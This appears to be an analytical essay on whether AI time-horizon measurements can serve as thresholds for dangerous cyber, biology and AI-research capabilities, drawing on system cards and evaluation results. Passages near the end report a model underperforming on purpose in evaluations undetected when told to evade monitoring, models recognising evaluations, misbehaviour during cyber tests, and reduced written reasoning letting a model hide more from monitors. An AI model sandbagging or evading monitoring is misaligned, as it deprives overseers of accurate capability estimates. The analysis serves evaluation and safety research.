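Models cross the same danger threshold at different horizons. If the developer sets the mark at the typical horizon for crossing, about half of all models will become dangerous before they reach it. To miss only one dangerous model in 20, the developer has to choose a lower mark:

$$\text{mark}=h_{\text{typical}}\times 2^{-1.645\,\sigma},\qquad \sigma=s\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

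Here *σ* is the typical error in doublings, assumed to follow a bell curve, and *R*² now refers to predicting log-horizons from danger scores. With the spread of the models in Donahue's data (*s* = 2.4 doublings), and horizons that double every four months, the results for three assumed values of *R*² are:

| R² | Typical scatter | Mark must be lower by | Ordinary models reach the mark early by |
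|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.1 months | a factor of 1.8 | 3.5 months |
| 0.85 | 3.7 months | a factor of 2.9 | 6.1 months |
| 0.70 | 5.3 months | a factor of 4.5 | 8.6 months |

The scatter in months is more useful than the R² for setting a threshold. Even with an R² of 0.85, which would look impressive in most studies, the developer would have to treat ordinary models as dangerous six months too soon.

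If Epoch's "contingent" explanation is right, the scatter will also grow when developers' priorities diverge, and a mark based on past models will go out of date.

### A model seven months ahead on cyber

Suppose models have typically crossed a developer's cyber threshold when their time horizons reached 12 hours, so the developer sets its mark at 12 hours. A hypothetical new model is seven months ahead of the trend on cyber, the lead that Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, but its time horizon is exactly on trend.

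An ordinary model would need seven more months to become as good at hacking, and by then its horizon would be longer. If horizons double every four months, the mark is too high for the new model by a factor of

$$2^{7/4}\approx 3.4$$

A model with this lead would cross the cyber threshold at a horizon of about 3.6 hours, far below the mark. Epoch's 90% interval for the lead, 3 to 13 months, gives factors from 1.7 to 9.5, so the horizon at crossing could be anywhere from 7.1 down to 1.3 hours.

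The real Mythos Preview was probably also somewhat ahead of trend on its horizon. If a model were two months ahead on its horizon and seven months ahead on cyber, the factor would be 2.4.

The factor also depends on how fast horizons grow. It would be 2 with a doubling time of seven months and 5.3 with METR's 89 days. The developer gets its warning seven months late in both cases, but the same delay produces a larger error in hours when horizons grow faster.

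Such a model would be less surprising if the scatter were larger. With an R² of 0.95, only about one model in 1,800 should be at least seven months ahead, compared with one in 33 at 0.85 and one in 11 at 0.70. Mythos Preview was one of a small number of frontier models, which suggests that the scatter is fairly large or that extreme cases are more common than a bell curve implies. However, its lead may have been only three months, which would be unremarkable even with an R² of 0.95.

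Even a well-placed horizon mark can fail to give advance warning if capabilities rise sharply from one model to the next. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test of breaking into software like that used in its own systems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and GPT-6 Astra on ten. If a developer measured only finished models, one release could pass both the horizon mark and the danger threshold. Measuring models during training would help, and it would also catch changes between versions of one model, which AISI says can noticeably alter estimates of frontier capabilities without a new release.

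### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

Developers' past decisions offer a test of whether one number would have been enough. OpenAI rates its models separately for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, its term for AI research ability. Its two danger levels are High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

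OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High in cyber. Later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) split two models released on the same day:

| Model | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | below High |
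| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High |

(GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to reach High in AI self-improvement, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have been below it.)

A single number per model could reproduce this table with two cutoffs, a lower one for cyber and a higher one for AI self-improvement, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest, GPT-6.2 Astra highest and the other two models in between. One cutoff for both risks would fail, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are over the cyber threshold but under the one for AI self-improvement.

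This is weak support for using one number. The two marks would have to be chosen after seeing the decisions, and release-date confounding would usually produce an order like this even if the abilities were separate. Ruling out a single number would require one model that is over the cyber threshold but under the AI research threshold, and another that is over the AI research threshold but under the cyber threshold.

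The evidence behind the ratings was also more complicated than a single number compared with a threshold. OpenAI's experts told GPT-6 Astra to attack a browser and an operating system, without giving it ideas or directions. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours. These are the agent's running times, so they aren't time horizons. Irregular, however, observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. OpenAI had to decide what counted as hardened and how much weight to give each result.

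It's also unclear which time horizon would correspond to OpenAI's threshold for AI research. In one test, Astra was given 41 problems from real research experiments, mostly bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours to days to fix. It solved 78% of them. That seems to imply a time horizon of many hours, but the score was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

Anthropic's models are a better example of abilities advancing unevenly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the model past the first of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds, but not the second, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. It judged Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research, with neither model past the threshold for that area.

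The two models were much less alike in hacking. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is weaker at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. A few weeks of general progress may explain part of that lead, but probably not most of it. A horizon figure that put Opus 5 and Mythos 5 close together would therefore be roughly right about AI research but would understate their difference in hacking.

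Some decisions depend on how models behave rather than on their ability, so no measure of capability could prompt them. In its September system card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because uncertainty had increased after incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber evaluations.

People still disagree about whether Anthropic has met its AI research threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes an amended version of the company's share-sale filing, which says the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, at METR, thinks it already has. A time horizon could settle this only if both sides had agreed beforehand on how long a horizon would meet the threshold.

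### Advantages of a single figure

One practical advantage of a single horizon figure is that it takes less work to obtain than a full set of evaluations. To assess GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used six automated cyber benchmarks, attacks supervised by experts, Irregular's three sets of challenges and five AI research tests, in addition to its work on biology. A small company or government office could not easily repeat this for every new model, but it could look up a horizon measured in hours, and its staff could understand roughly what the number meant.

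A horizon can also remain useful for longer than individual danger tests. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them, and it replaced older AI research tests for similar reasons. Scores on the new tests can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones, whereas METR can add longer tasks and keep reporting horizons in hours. This advantage is limited, because METR also ran short of difficult tasks, and its horizons shifted when it changed the suite.

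Outsiders cannot repeat some dangerous capability evaluations. In one of OpenAI's AI research tests, models must write fast code for the company's own hardware, and the debugging test uses OpenAI's private experiments. An independent organisation can measure time horizons without access to either, and can use the same tasks for models from competing companies.

Testing ordinary software work is also useful because refusals are less likely to obscure the result. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. OpenAI treats 80% as a warning level, so whether Astra reached it depends on how refusals are counted. A model has little reason to refuse to fix a bug or convert a data file, so its time horizon avoids most of this ambiguity.

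A threshold fixed in advance also gives a company less room to interpret awkward results in its own favour. But calculating the horizon can still involve choices that greatly change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would fall below a 12-hour threshold under METR's standard rule for handling cheating and far above it under the other two rules.

### How a single figure can fail

A horizon threshold based on past models would tend to miss the danger from Mythos Preview, which is unusually strong at hacking, and to overstate the danger from Opus 5, whose developer held that skill back. The second error matters too, because the developer might restrict a useful model unnecessarily. Software horizons are least informative about biology. For example, Astra was far better than Sol at hacking but no better at predicting which altered viral shells would package successfully.

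A horizon threshold would also affect what developers do. A company that trains heavily on tasks like METR's can lengthen its models' horizons without making them much better at hacking. If several such models passed the threshold and proved harmless in fuller tests, the company might raise the threshold. A more specialised model could later be dangerous while still below the new one.

If passing the mark brings burdensome restrictions, developers have the opposite incentive, to make the measured horizon shorter. A developer could submit an earlier checkpoint, limit the number of tokens or use weaker agent software, none of which would make the released model safer. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's gain from a larger token budget, with no change to the model, was as large as the error in the seven-month example. Rules for using a mark would therefore have to specify the checkpoint, token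 budget and software, and preferably leave the measurement to someone other than the developer.

The model itself could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in evaluations without being detected when it was told to evade monitoring. The finding doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted. But there are increasing signs that models know when they are being evaluated, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects this to make evaluations more misleading. If safeguards depended on one suite, a model could avoid them by underperforming on that suite alone.

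### Three ways to use a horizon

These problems matter more for some uses of the horizon than for others, because the uses need different things from the correlation:

| Use | What a developer does | What the correlation must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | Adds safeguards when the horizon passes a mark | Very little scatter near the threshold, for every risk and every kind of model |
| Screen | Runs full danger tests when the horizon passes a low mark | Almost no dangerous models with short horizons |
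| Part of a profile | Considers separate horizons alongside danger tests | A link between each horizon and danger tests in the same field |

As a sole trigger, one horizon has to work for several risks at once. Suppose a developer sets marks so that each of three risks has a 5% chance of going unnoticed when a model crosses its threshold. If the three errors are independent, and a model crosses all three thresholds, the chance of missing at least one is

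$$1-0.95^3\approx 14\%$$

The developer could set lower time-horizon thresholds, but would then restrict more harmless models. It would also need the relationship between time horizons and dangerous capability scores to hold for unusual models, which an average doesn't show. The evidence from Mythos Preview and Opus 5 is enough to make it unwise to use time horizon as the only trigger for restrictions, even though the exact size of the scatter is unknown.

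A screen needs a weaker relationship. Long horizons may go with either high or low danger scores, as long as models with short horizons are almost never dangerous. The developer should run the full tests when

$$P(\text{dangerous})>\frac{\text{cost of testing}}{\text{cost of missing a dangerous model}}$$

If testing costs $1 million and a missed model causes $1 billion of harm, the developer should test any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. With an R² of 0.85 and the scatter assumed earlier, full testing should then begin at about one-seventh of the time horizon at which models typically cross the threshold. If they typically cross it at 12 hours, full testing should begin at about 1.6 hours.

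Claude Opus 4 already had a horizon of 1.7 hours in 2025. A developer of frontier models that followed this rule would therefore test every new flagship model, and measuring the horizon first would not reduce its testing. Screening makes more sense for the much larger number of small, cheap and open models. METR or another organisation would then have to measure horizons for many more of these models, or estimate them from a general capability index with some additional error.

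A screen should also have exceptions for models whose training makes the usual relationship between horizon and evaluation scores doubtful. If a company trains a small model specifically to find and exploit software flaws, it should run the cyber tests regardless of the model's horizon. The same applies to a model that gets much better tools or a much larger token budget after release.

A profile keeps the horizons for different kinds of work separate. AISI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning and estimated a 50% horizon of 30.9 minutes, about 8.6 times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase would have taken about two years at the doubling time *Think Fast* found for maths and science tasks done without written reasoning, but it happened within one model generation.

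The change matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that needs to write less can hide more. A single figure that averaged this horizon (on a logarithmic scale) with three unchanged horizons would show only a 1.7-fold increase instead of the 8.6-fold one. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, so the true increase could be smaller.

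METR already uses time horizons as one piece of evidence among several. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, says that METR's time horizons for Claude models informed its impression of their abilities. METR also considered early MirrorCode results, experience with Claude Opus 4.6 in public use, and private evidence from Anthropic, including monitoring for faster AI research.

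The correlations between fields are still useful in a profile because they help evaluators notice results that need explaining. If a model's cyber horizon is much shorter than its other horizons would predict, evaluators can retest the model before accepting the low score. If the cyber horizon is much longer, they can run the expensive tests on hardened systems sooner.

A profile of several horizons takes more work than a single figure, because each horizon needs its own tasks and human completion times. Evaluators would have to use ordinary test scores for skills where human time hardly predicts difficulty. They would need to check even a good cyber horizon against realistic attacks, because AISI warns that its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.
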